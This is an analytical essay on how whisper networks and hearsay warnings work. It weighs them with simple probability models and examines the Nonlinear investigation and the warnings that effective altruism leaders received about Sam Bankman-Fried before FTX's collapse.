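In *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines*, the philosopher Cuonzo (2026) distinguishes gossip from rumor. Gossip is roughly a claim about a person that the speaker would not want to make in front of them. It can rest on excellent evidence, since the speaker may have seen the event. A rumor is a claim that people pass along, often with "I heard that", without anyone taking responsibility for its truth. Cuonzo finds gossip morally doubtful because it hides something from its subject, though she accepts it when graduate students with few other options warn each other about a professor. She objects to rumor because the evidence is poor.

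Whisper networks tend to turn gossip into rumor as details drop out in the retelling. The first listener hears that a founder shouted at an employee in March when she asked about her pay. The second hears that he shouts at staff, and the third that he is abusive. The third listener does not know what he did, to whom, how often, or when. People omit some of these details to protect the source, but later listeners would need them to check the story.

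The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied this kind of loss in the 1940s. One volunteer described a picture to a second who could not see it, the second described it to a third, and so on. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. Allport and Postman also proposed that a rumor spreads more strongly when its subject is important and the evidence is ambiguous. Cuonzo objects that celebrity rumors spread fast without being important to anyone, and suggests replacing "importance" with "interest". Under either version, a vague warning about a famous founder should spread further than a precise one about an unknown manager.

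Gossip also has social uses that do not depend on accuracy. Cuonzo cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's theory that gossip replaced grooming as a way for early humans to form alliances, and notes that people often use it to damage someone's reputation. Someone may therefore pass on a warning partly to win a friend or weaken a competitor, whether or not it is true.

Many people never hear the warning at all. Cuonzo describes a mathematical model by Nekovee and colleagues that treats a rumor like a disease. A spreader who meets someone new passes the rumor on at a rate λ, and a spreader who meets someone who already knows it stops spreading at a rate α. If everybody mixes at random, the share of people who never hear the rumor, u, satisfies

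u = e^(−(1 + λ/α)(1 − u)).

When the two rates are equal, about 20% of people never hear the warning. If people are more cautious and pass it on at half that rate, the share rises to about 42%. In real networks, newcomers and outsiders know the fewest insiders, so they are the most likely to take a job without hearing the warning. AfterMeToo lists this first among the problems with whisper networks.

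Rybko (2025) argues that people use whisper networks to make up for weak reporting systems, but that these networks can themselves enable epistemic injustice, the philosophical term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers, for instance by disbelieving them out of prejudice. A network that warns only well-connected people arguably wrongs those it leaves out in a similar way.

### How everyone can know and nobody act

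Adkins describes the sexual predation of Jeffrey Epstein and Harvey Weinstein as an open secret that lasted well over a decade. She says far too many people went along with it because of the men's wealth and status. But well-meaning people can also fail to act, because each may assume that someone closer to the events has already told the decision-makers.

Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n people know of a problem and each would gain b if somebody reported it, but whoever reports it pays a cost c that is smaller than b. A single witness would report it. With several witnesses, each has a reason to wait for the others. If all of them are equally likely to report, and none could do better by changing their behavior, the chance that nobody reports is

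(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

When the cost is half the benefit, this chance is 25% with two witnesses and 46% with ten, and it approaches 50% as the number of witnesses grows.

The formula assumes that witnesses know how many others there are. In a whisper network they usually don't, because they have promised not to discuss the matter, so everyone may know about the conduct without knowing that the others do. An engineer may think that the directors know and have chosen to tolerate it. A director who has heard one vague remark may think the conduct can't be serious, since no employee has complained.

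### Weighing hearsay

Someone who hears a warning has to decide how far to believe it. Using Bayes' rule, they would multiply the odds that the charge is true, as judged before hearing the evidence, by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false.

Suppose that 5% of leaders commit serious misconduct, and that people are four times likelier to give a damaging account of a guilty leader than of an innocent one. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 19. One account raises them to 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. Three independent accounts multiply the starting odds by 4 × 4 × 4, which raises them to 64 to 19, or about 77%. But if three friends all heard the story from the same former employee, their reports count as one account and the chance is still about 17%.

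| What the listener has heard | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the charge is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5% |
| One account, or three retellings of it | 4 | 17% |
| Two independent accounts | 16 | 46% |
| Three independent accounts | 64 | 77% |

Even 17% may be too high for a story that has passed through several people. Suppose that former employees tell a damaging story about 40% of guilty leaders and 10% of innocent ones, and that each retelling has a 5% chance of turning a harmless story into a damaging one. After three retellings, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.1, and the chance that the charge is true falls from 17% to 10%.

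The practical rule is to trace each account to its source before counting it. A listener can ask each friend whether they saw the conduct themselves and, if not, who told them. A friend who has promised to keep the source's name secret may still be able to say whether that person worked at the company in 2021 or 2022. Some reporting systems match separate reports for the same purpose.

Two witnesses may also be only partly independent. If they lived through the same events and compared notes, one account makes the other more likely whether or not the charge is true. Given both accounts, the probability that the charge is true would then be somewhere between 17% and 46%.

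*Disbelief, Inaction, and the Persistence of Harassment and Assault* (Daily Nous, 2017) quotes different advice about harassment from the philosophers Helen Beebee and Heather Widdows. They tell listeners not to ask the accuser for proof, and to believe her unless there is a credible reason to think she is lying. In Bayesian terms, they think false accounts are so rare that the likelihood ratio is far above four. At a ratio of 50, one account would raise the chance that the accusation is true from 5% to 72%. Their advice may suit someone who hears the story from the accuser, but it does not suit hearsay, because a story can change in the retelling without anyone lying.

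The writer Evette Dionne complains, in Stanford University's *Whisper Networks*, that people call credible allegations gossip to undermine them. Her objection is reasonable, because an allegation can be called gossip however good the evidence is, and a first-hand account given over a drink can be as good as one in a formal complaint.

How sure a listener needs to be depends on what they plan to do. If such a story has a 17% chance of being true, about five of every six people accused this way are innocent, so firing or publicly naming all of them would wrong most of them. But a 17% chance is enough reason for a job applicant to insist on a written contract.

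### The Nonlinear investigation

Most of these problems arose in 2023, when Ben Pace investigated Nonlinear, a small organization founded by Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz. Nonlinear ran projects for people in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Pace worked for Lightcone, which maintains LessWrong and at the time ran shared offices for the same community.

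In March 2023 Woods and Spartz's brother Drew asked to visit the offices. Pace (2023) recounts in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* that the references Woods had listed were positive, but another contact strongly advised against the visit, having heard from former employees who felt exploited over pay. Pace allowed the visit, reasoning that people could easily abuse a system that bars visitors on vague, anonymous descriptions. On the first day, someone else in the office told him privately about two employees who had had terrible experiences and feared reprisals. Pace now had two warnings, but both seem to have come from the same two former employees, whom he later called Alice and Chloe.

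Pace proposed to post a one-paragraph notice in the offices' chat, but his informant asked him not to, fearing severe consequences for Alice and Chloe. According to his *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), similar objections, which he thought legitimate, kept him from sharing what he knew at almost every later step. The two women expected that people would dismiss a weak accusation and that Nonlinear would then quietly retaliate.

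The notice led to six months of part-time work, about 320 hours of Pace's time by his own estimate. He interviewed 10 to 15 people who had dealt with Nonlinear, promised most of them strict confidentiality, and read messages and bank records. Many of the people he interviewed said they had had ethical concerns about Nonlinear but hadn't known what to do. After publication, he paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each out of his own money. Pace did not want to do such work again, and guessed that it would take about $800,000 a year to make it worthwhile for Lightcone to have someone do it full-time.

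Pace published his post in early September. He alleged that Alice and Chloe had lived and traveled with the founders for very little pay, without legal employment and cut off from other people. He also alleged that they feared retaliation if they complained. He reported that Emerson Spartz boasted of intimidating business opponents, and he interpreted some of Woods' text messages as a veiled threat to Alice's career. At the top of the post, Pace told readers that he had searched for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture.

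Nonlinear published its rebuttal on December 12, with an appendix of about 200 pages. It called the accusations almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated. It said the two women had damaged its reputation for a year and a half while it did not retaliate, and that Alice had a history of accusing people. According to Nonlinear, Woods' messages warned only that she would tell her own side if Alice kept spreading falsehoods, and Spartz had told his business stories to help others defend themselves.

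Two outsiders examined the dispute in detail. Brennan, a blogger, read the whole rebuttal, which was more than 70,000 words long. TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer and law student, criticized the investigation in *Effective Aspersions* (2023).

| Subject | Pace's post | Nonlinear's reply | The outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Chloe expected a package worth about $75,000 a year but received $1,000 a month plus living costs | Her contract and recorded interviews made the terms clear; the package was worth about $70,000 | Brennan: both women knew the terms, but the total includes flights, a car and a laptop that Chloe needed for work |
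| Late payment | Alice ran short of money partly while waiting for Nonlinear to pay her | It paid on time; Alice had not filed her expenses | *Effective Aspersions*: records contradict parts of Alice's account. Brennan: her April stipend arrived in mid-June and her May stipend in July |
| Living apart | The two could not live apart from the founders | Alice spent two of her four months elsewhere | Brennan: Pace seems to have meant separate housing at Nonlinear's expense |
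| Food | When Alice was ill, nobody would go out for vegan food; the post noted that Nonlinear disputed this | The house had vegan food, and the founders went out for more | *Effective Aspersions*: the claim is false, and Pace had enough information to know it |
| Drugs | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | She asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy | *Effective Aspersions*: the wording misled readers. Brennan: it was still a request to commit a felony |
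| Staff | About seven employees and interns | 21 people | Brennan: at least 12 to 14, depending on who counts as an employee |

How much two complaints prove depends on how many people could have complained. Nonlinear stresses that only two of its 21 people did. If 10% of people leave a decent organization with a serious grievance, the chance of at least two such grievances among 21 people is about 64%, so two would be unremarkable. But by Pace's count, Alice and Chloe were the only employees who worked in person with the founders, and they are the better comparison group because the post was mostly about living and working in one household. If their experiences were independent, the chance that both would leave a decent employer with a serious grievance is only 1%. They were not fully independent, so the true figure is higher. Nonlinear has since stopped living with its employees and dropped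 the pay arrangement.

Brennan found that the two sides largely agreed on the arrangement, in which Alice and Chloe worked for the founders, lived and socialized with them, and took advice from them about their private lives. Woods mainly objected that Pace described good things as bad. Brennan considered Pace's mistakes typical of a first-time investigative journalist. But Brennan also found that the rebuttal repeatedly put paraphrases in quotation marks and misrepresented what Pace and Chloe had said, and strongly condemned the rebuttal for publishing private information about Alice.

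### Whether publication was fair

Less than a week before the publication date he had agreed with his sources, Pace told Nonlinear that he intended to publish. About 60 hours before publication, he spoke to the founders for three hours. They said his list of claims contained fabrications and asked for a week to gather evidence. Pace and Oliver Habryka, his colleague at Lightcone, refused. Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, saw a draft the day before publication and warned of errors. Pace corrected some of them, but when Greenberg sent message records about another claim two hours before publication, Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post. Nonlinear threatened to sue for libel if the post appeared without the extra week. It did not sue, and said a lawsuit would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

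*Effective Aspersions* argues that the long investigation could not make up for the short hearing. The most serious claims were mostly about times and places where only five people were present, and Pace hardly questioned three of those people until the last few days. The three-hour call was less than 1% of the 320 hours he spent investigating.

TracingWoodgrains and Habryka wrote a hypothetical version of the case and put it to three journalists, two of whom employed TracingWoodgrains. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Jesse Singal said the decision depended on whether the accused could produce evidence quickly. Helen Lewis of The Atlantic said an investigation "isn't done until it's done" and so warned against promising sources a publication date.

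Habryka saw the threat to sue as intimidation and a reason to publish at once. He also argued that sources are most exposed after the accused has seen the charges but before the public has. In the comments under *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, Pace agreed that his process had put Nonlinear at a disadvantage. He wrote that this would normally be unfair, but that he had done it because the threat of retaliation was credible. If the threat was not real, he wrote, he had made "a fairly serious mistake".

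Fear of retaliation is a good reason not to let the accused delay a story indefinitely. But it is a weaker reason to refuse a fixed one-week delay after six months of work, when Nonlinear already knew who the two women were and was offering documents about specific claims. Nonlinear's full reply took 14 weeks, but a few contracts and messages provided within a week could have corrected several of the errors.

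After the rebuttal, Pace said in *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies* that he was investigating the two or three of its claims that most contradicted his post and would publish the results. In a later review of *Effective Aspersions*, TracingWoodgrains wrote that almost a year and a half had passed without a reply from Lightcone.

### Defamation law and promises of confidentiality

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements of fact that damage their reputation. In the US, a private person generally has to show that the speaker was at least careless about the truth. A public figure has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

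Adding "I heard that" offers little protection against a defamation claim. *Effective Aspersions* cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, under which a person who repeats a defamatory claim is as liable as the one who first made it, even if they name their source and say they don't believe it. Calling the claim an opinion doesn't help either if it implies false facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper that had printed a witness's false accusations against a candidate for judge without listening to a recording that could have contradicted her.

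Private warnings have somewhat more protection. Many states protect good-faith statements between people with a shared interest in the subject, such as a former manager and a prospective employer. The speaker loses this protection by lying or by recklessly disregarding whether the statement is true.

These rules discourage people from inventing accusations or repeating them carelessly. They also silence people whose warnings are true, because a defendant usually has to pay lawyers long before a court decides who is right. If a lawsuit would cost $200,000 to defend, a 5% chance of being sued is an expected cost of $10,000. *Effective Aspersions* defends the threat to sue as a legitimate response to a reputational attack. A commenter replied that the wealthy notoriously abuse such threats to shut down criticism. Lightcone had the money to defend itself and published despite the threat, but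 a former employee with small savings might well have given in, even if the warning was entirely true.

Promises of confidentiality also hold back both true and false warnings. Few of Pace's sources would have talked without such promises. Four spoke only on condition that he not share their information with the Community Health team, which handles complaints in the movement and is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Pace called that team an "institutionalized whisper network", because many people confide in it but it can seldom use what they say. His own promises made it hard to ask Nonlinear about specific allegations. In March he admitted to colleagues that he did not know which questions he could ask to give the founders a fair chance.

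Yet the same promises kept Pace from publishing what he had first heard, some of which was wrong. His informant wrote in March that Nonlinear had failed to pay employees what it promised, but Pace later decided this was not entirely accurate. Two people who had talked with Alice believed that Nonlinear had paid her nothing or $500, when she had received about $8,000.

### Openness and protection for the accused

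Pace favors sharing suspicions early. *Effective Aspersions* quotes him as saying that he would rather announce that he thinks a terrible accusation is 25% likely to be true than wait until he is 90% sure. Some members of this community had kept their doubts about Sam Bankman-Fried private before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, and the community had reason to regret that silence. Keeping accusations private does not reliably protect the accused either. Before Pace's post, the Centre for Effective Altruism had already stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at conferences, and Woods describes a year and a half of rejection based on rumors. Once the accusations were public, Nonlinear could answer them one by one, and people considering a job there could read both sides.

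However, if Pace's estimates are accurate, three of every four people he names at 25% probability are innocent of the charge. Readers may also discount an accusation less carefully than its author hopes, and many will have stopped following the matter by the time a reply appears. *Effective Aspersions* prefers the procedure of an earlier investigation in the same community. Its investigators held that anyone accused should promptly learn of the accusations and be able to present evidence and propose witnesses. At the main subject's request, they also left unsubstantiated allegations about him out of their report.

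The strength of the evidence should determine how widely a warning goes. A single second-hand story may justify privately warning someone about to take a job, if the speaker explains where the story came from and how uncertain it is. Publishing a name calls for independent accounts and a real chance for the accused to answer.

An answer from the accused also helps everyone else judge the charge. Suppose two independent accounts have raised the chance of misconduct to 46%. Suppose also that 60% of innocent leaders could produce a document that seems to refute the charge, but only 10% of guilty ones could. If the leader produces one, the chance of misconduct drops to about 12%. If the leader has a fair opportunity to produce one and doesn't, it rises to about 66%.

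## Warnings to funders and investors

An insider who cannot persuade a leader, or is afraid to try, can warn the leader's funders. The leader cannot fire funders, who are outside the chain of command. They can refuse a grant, require audited accounts before paying, or stop vouching for the leader in public. A funder loses little by withdrawing an endorsement, but doing so can hurt a founder whose reputation attracts customers and staff.

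Funders also have reasons to do nothing. They can lose a deal or part of an investment if they act on a warning, and few have any duty to record it, investigate it or tell the person who raised it what happened. The pressure to do nothing is greatest when the people warned depend on donations from the accused for their own projects. Leaders of effective altruism ended up in this position with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His charitable fund was a large backer of AI safety work in 2022, and FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic.

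### The split at Alameda Research

Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in the fall of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that nearly all the early staff belonged to the effective altruism movement and that the founders planned to give it half the profits. Crypto investors outside the movement did not take them seriously, so the money came from people within it. Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022) reports that Luke Ding, a former currency trader, lent $6 million and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether, at 43% interest.

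Within months Alameda had lost track of millions of dollars and recorded some losses as profits. On March 22, 2018, Ding visited the office and said he and Tallinn were calling in most of their loans, according to documents obtained by Semafor. Tallinn says he never heard of any mismanagement and recalled his loans mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. So the recall, the strongest step the two funders could take, may not have been a response to poor management.

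In early April, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried. In a planning document that TIME reviewed, they accused him of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. Two people told TIME that he had registered himself as Alameda's sole owner, although the executives believed they had agreed on 40%. The executives offered to buy him out and threatened to quit otherwise. He refused, and all four left, along with about half of the 30 employees. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on the job, had to leave the country. Bankman-Fried declined, through a lawyer, to answer TIME's detailed questions.

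Mac Aulay later said she quit because of "100 small things", according to DL News' *‘Manipulative’ SBF led Alameda’s co-founder to quit in 2018*. A busy outsider who hears only a few of them may think the two founders just didn't get along.

### Who heard, and what they say they heard

Four people told TIME that in 2018 Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three leaders of effective altruism. The three were Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund; and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that shares many of the movement's aims.

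TIME's sources say that at least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, and that people repeatedly told him and Beckstead that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had lied, and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. A senior figure in the movement wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". In 2018, the trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose US board included Bankman-Fried, also considered allegations that his business practices were unethical. A source in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) said they took no action. The Centre declined to comment.

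MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, recalls milder warnings and says he heard of the dispute only afterwards and did not know who was right. The people who had left described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, bad at handling conflict, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return. MacAskill asked the investor closest to the dispute, whom he considered the most reliable source, whether Bankman-Fried should leave the Centre's board, and the investor saw no need. Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019, which MacAskill attributes to a general reform of the board. A source told TIME that in the same year the Centre carried out an internal investigation related to Alameda.

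The two accounts differ most over ethics. The complaints MacAskill lists concern bad management, while TIME's sources say they told him about dishonesty. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, a long post on the movement's forum, points out that he has not denied hearing ethical concerns. It also notes that TIME dates the first warnings to the weeks before the April confrontation, which conflicts with his memory of hearing only later. MacAskill showed a draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and says they found it accurate. Outsiders cannot compare these people with TIME's sources, because they are anonymous and so are most of the sources. Both accounts may be honest, since different people could have told him different things, and since "reckless" and "dishonest" can describe the same incident.

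One conversation, a phone call between Mac Aulay and MacAskill in late 2018, is especially contested. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer who was with Mac Aulay in an airport during the call, told TIME that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened Tara". Interviewed by Greenberg (2024) in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?*, MacAskill said he did not remember threatening anyone and had contacted the person concerned. By his account, they agreed that the conversation had been heated, but she did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He also remembered it being about something other than the Alameda split.

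Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an investigation was under way. Karnofsky later wrote that he could not remember a warning from Mac Aulay and found no sign of one in his email, though he did not rule it out. In 2018 he had heard that Bankman-Fried left people confused or misled, though there was often some doubt about whether this was intentional. Karnofsky made some effort to understand the concerns, felt "vaguely nervous" and discussed them privately, but never saw a clear case for acting in public.

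Karnofsky's reason for holding back later, when Bankman-Fried had become a large donor, applies to many funders. Open Philanthropy was then one of two major funders in the field. Without very strong evidence, attacking the other or pressing charities to avoid its money would have seemed "strangely territorial". But a funder can do a lot without attacking another. Open Philanthropy could have asked privately who sat on FTX's board, or told the charities it supported what questions to ask before taking the money. Karnofsky wishes he had asked whether the movement needed to distance itself.

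Some people with first-hand knowledge said nothing. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his closeness to MacAskill discouraged anyone who hoped to work in the movement from speaking up. A person who did speak up said Bankman-Fried in effect told critics that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them.

Contracts probably mattered less than at OpenAI. Commenting on the resignation statement that Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues published in November 2022, a former employee of the Centre claimed that most of those who left Alameda had signed nondisclosure agreements in exchange for severance pay. Two people who had left at the time replied that their agreements did not forbid criticism, and one of the claim's sources accepted that they had probably misremembered.

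### The money that followed

Bankman-Fried started FTX in the spring of 2019, and by the end of 2021 investors valued it at about $40 billion. The FTX Future Fund, which he used to make large gifts, opened in February 2022 with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. Kahn (2022) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund had awarded $160 million by September 1. TIME puts the total at more than $160 million in under nine months.

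About $33 million of this, a fifth of the fund's grants, went to organizations connected to MacAskill: $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute. None of it was a salary for advising the fund, but people can depend on funding for their life's work as much as on personal income. Someone who had worked with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich.

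Charities also had a financial reason to accept the money. Suppose a donor offers $10 million, and there is a 10% chance that the donor is a fraud and a court will order the charity to return all of it. On average, the charity can still expect to keep $9 million. If it considers only cash, it should take the money, even after a warning that it thinks is 10% likely to be true. The main harms from accepting a fraudster's money are the damage to the charity's reputation and the help its name gives the fraudster in attracting customers.

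A cautious charity might therefore take the money but refuse to praise the donor. MacAskill did some of this by arguing to keep FTX's name off the Future Fund, because he thought it was a mistake to attach a foundation to a crypto company. But in 2022 he also offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!", according to text messages that became public in a lawsuit.

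Nobody was responsible for gathering what people knew. After US prosecutors charged another crypto donor, Ben Delo, in 2020, the Centre hired an outside firm to research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Such checks normally cover things like court records and sanctions lists and would not uncover a private quarrel at a trading firm. A commenter on *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* doubted that any group in the movement outside FTX would have taken responsibility for spending $60,000 or more on an investigation. The Future Fund gave away so much that $60,000 is about 0.04% of the total.

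Further warnings had little effect. According to a New Yorker report cited in the same post, someone told a private chat group of the movement's leaders in July 2022 that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. A member of the group said there was "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill does not recall seeing the message. A commenter on MacAskill's reflections, Jonas V, says he told one person that FTX was spending recklessly and buying its own tokens to support their price. When he checked later, the person had forgotten most of it. Jonas V had estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10% chance per year of losing customers' money, though he was thinking of hacks and bad investments.

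At least one charity that applied to the fund turned its money down. The fund offered to support Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but the charity's trustees declined after due diligence and other checks, its founder Max Roser told Kahn. Roser did not say what the checks had found, so the trustees may have acted out of general caution about crypto.

### What the investigation established

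FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and could not. The Future Fund's team resigned, citing "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded its grants. MacAskill wrote that he felt rage at Bankman-Fried and "self-hatred for falling for this deception". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz read tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates* of December 2023. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this and added that the three FTX and Alameda executives who pleaded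 guilty had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

Effective Ventures published nothing else from the investigation. It said a fuller account could expose people who had spoken in confidence and give up legal privileges, but acknowledged that knowledge of a crime "isn't the only concern". The public finding therefore does not show who heard the 2018 warnings or what they did about them. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the organization's board, wrote that some leaders ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then showed no interest in reform. She called for a public investigation by outsiders. Some of the delay in answering had a legal cause. MacAskill says Mintz came close to threatening to quit if he published his recollections in 2023, because they might influence other witnesses.

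The two branches of Effective Ventures paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They also announced stricter checks on donors. A British inquiry found it unclear whether two trustees with FTX links were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse*. Anyone who brought those trustees a concern about FTX would also have been unsure which organization they were acting for.

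### How far the warnings predicted the fraud

Nobody who warned the movement's leaders in 2018 and 2019 says they reported a specific crime or foresaw the scale of what happened. Half of Alameda's staff walked out before FTX existed, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019.

| Subject | What colleagues described from early Alameda | What emerged after November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of money | The firm's own capital and its trading capital were one pool | US regulators alleged no meaningful distinction between FTX customers' money and Alameda's |
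| Records | No clear account of all trades; nobody knew how much money there was | FTX's new chief executive said he had never seen such a failure of controls |
| Honesty | Bankman-Fried misreported numbers and kept poor results from investors | He had assured customers that FTX did not use their deposits |
| Customers' deposits | No allegation | More than $8 billion missing |

The likeness is striking in hindsight, but some early signs were ambiguous. One commenter on MacAskill's reflections argues that a firm trading for itself has little need to keep its capital separate, so pooling it suggested incompetence more than fraud. The accusation of misleading investors is harder to excuse, because Alameda was trading largely with borrowed money.

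A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a funder could have concluded from a warning by colleagues. Suppose 2% of founders in a loosely regulated business go on to commit a major fraud. Suppose 60% of those founders face a revolt before the fraud by colleagues who accuse them of lying and keeping poor accounts, and 10% of the other founders face the same kind of revolt. Of 1,000 founders, 12 would face a revolt and later commit fraud, and 98 would face a revolt but never commit fraud. The chance of fraud after such a warning would be 12 in 110, or about 11%.

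This is more than five times the starting figure, yet a funder who publicly predicted fraud would be wrong about eight or nine times out of ten. The risk is still far too high for a funder to leave unchecked. According to MacAskill, FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. He thinks knowing this would have helped a lot more than collecting people's opinions of Bankman-Fried. A funder could easily have asked about all three without deciding whether Bankman-Fried was a liar.

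By 2022 many people had stopped believing the warnings because Alameda and FTX had done so well. The people who left had claimed both that Bankman-Fried was dishonest or reckless and that Alameda would fail. The second claim looked plainly wrong, so people doubted the first as well. One former employee wrote in March 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" after seeing the company succeed. But a company's success is weak evidence that its founder is honest, and a company with unreliable accounts may look more successful than it is.

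MacAskill also had better evidence. He reports that former critics advised the Future Fund, took its grants or traded on FTX, and that one of them kept most of his life savings there. A commenter objected that friendly behavior proved nothing, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to money. That objection holds for the grants, but it can't explain why a critic would keep his savings on FTX. People who risked their own money there had evidently stopped expecting a disaster.

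Professional investors also missed the fraud. MacAskill was reassured by the backing of well-known firms such as Sequoia and BlackRock, and Jonas V halved his estimate of the risk to 5% partly because Sequoia had invested and FTX had passed an audit. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave FTX a 1.3% chance of defaulting on customers' funds in 2022.

But an investment is a weaker endorsement than it appears. Suppose an investor expects to triple its money on average if a company is honest, and to lose everything if it is a fraud. With a 10% chance of fraud, it can still expect 2.7 times its money, so investing still makes sense. The investor can lose only its stake, but customers may lose all their deposits, which the investor's calculation leaves out. MacAskill now says nobody should rely on venture investors to detect fraud, partly because detecting it is often not in their interest.

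### What reference calls can find out

Investors try to learn about a founder's character by calling references. The founder supplies a list, and a careful investor also calls former colleagues who are not on it, which people in the industry call back-channel references. These calls are usually off the record, so a former employee can pass on a private warning without confronting the founder. Paul Gompers and colleagues surveyed nearly 900 venture capitalists for a 2020 paper and found that the average firm called ten references and spent 118 hours on due diligence per deal.

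References are much more informative when the investor, rather than the founder, chooses the referees. Suppose that 90% of a decent founder's former colleagues would recommend him, but only 50% of a dishonest founder's would. Either founder could easily find three admirers among 20 colleagues, so three glowing references from his own list are almost no evidence of honesty. If the investor picks three colleagues at random, all three will recommend the decent founder 73% of the time and the dishonest one only 12.5% of the time. An investor who began with a 10% suspicion that the founder was dishonest could lower it to about 2% after three good calls. If one of the three didn't recommend him, the suspicion would rise only to about 15%.

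Reference calls are also less informative when a dishonest founder has become rich and influential. If 80% of his former colleagues now recommend him as a result, three good calls lower the estimated probability that he is dishonest from 10% to 7%.

In ordinary hiring, references are modest predictors of job performance. In a 1998 review of decades of research, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported a correlation of 0.26 between reference checks and later performance, which means references accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance between employees. Because that figure is about job performance, it may not hold for how honestly a founder treats investors.

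By 2022, back-channel calls about Bankman-Fried would probably have gone well for him. Some people with job offers from the FTX Foundation asked former Alameda staff for advice before joining, and as far as MacAskill knows, nobody advised against it. MacAskill himself asked a successful crypto investor outside the movement, who told him, "He is a god." These callers got opinions, which had changed with FTX's fortunes. A caller who asked the former staff what they had witnessed in 2018 and why they had left might still have learned about the missing records and the quarrel over ownership.

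### When a funder joins the board

A funder who takes a board seat gains the power to question executives, but becomes less of an outsider. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit. Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

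The arrangement drew criticism within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted a respected safety funder's endorsement instead. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter in a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, replied that young organizations normally offer seats to major funders, and described Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." This makes the seat sound less like a purchase, but it supports Hoffman's premise that OpenAI did not need the money, in which case threatening to withhold it would have given Open Philanthropy little leverage.

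Karnofsky has also said that the grant was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and never crucial. That is clearly true of the period after Microsoft invested billions, but it was less clear at the time. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied roughly a fifth of the total. Such a donor could have had real influence in 2018, but outsiders can't easily establish whether Karnofsky's presence on the board changed any decision.

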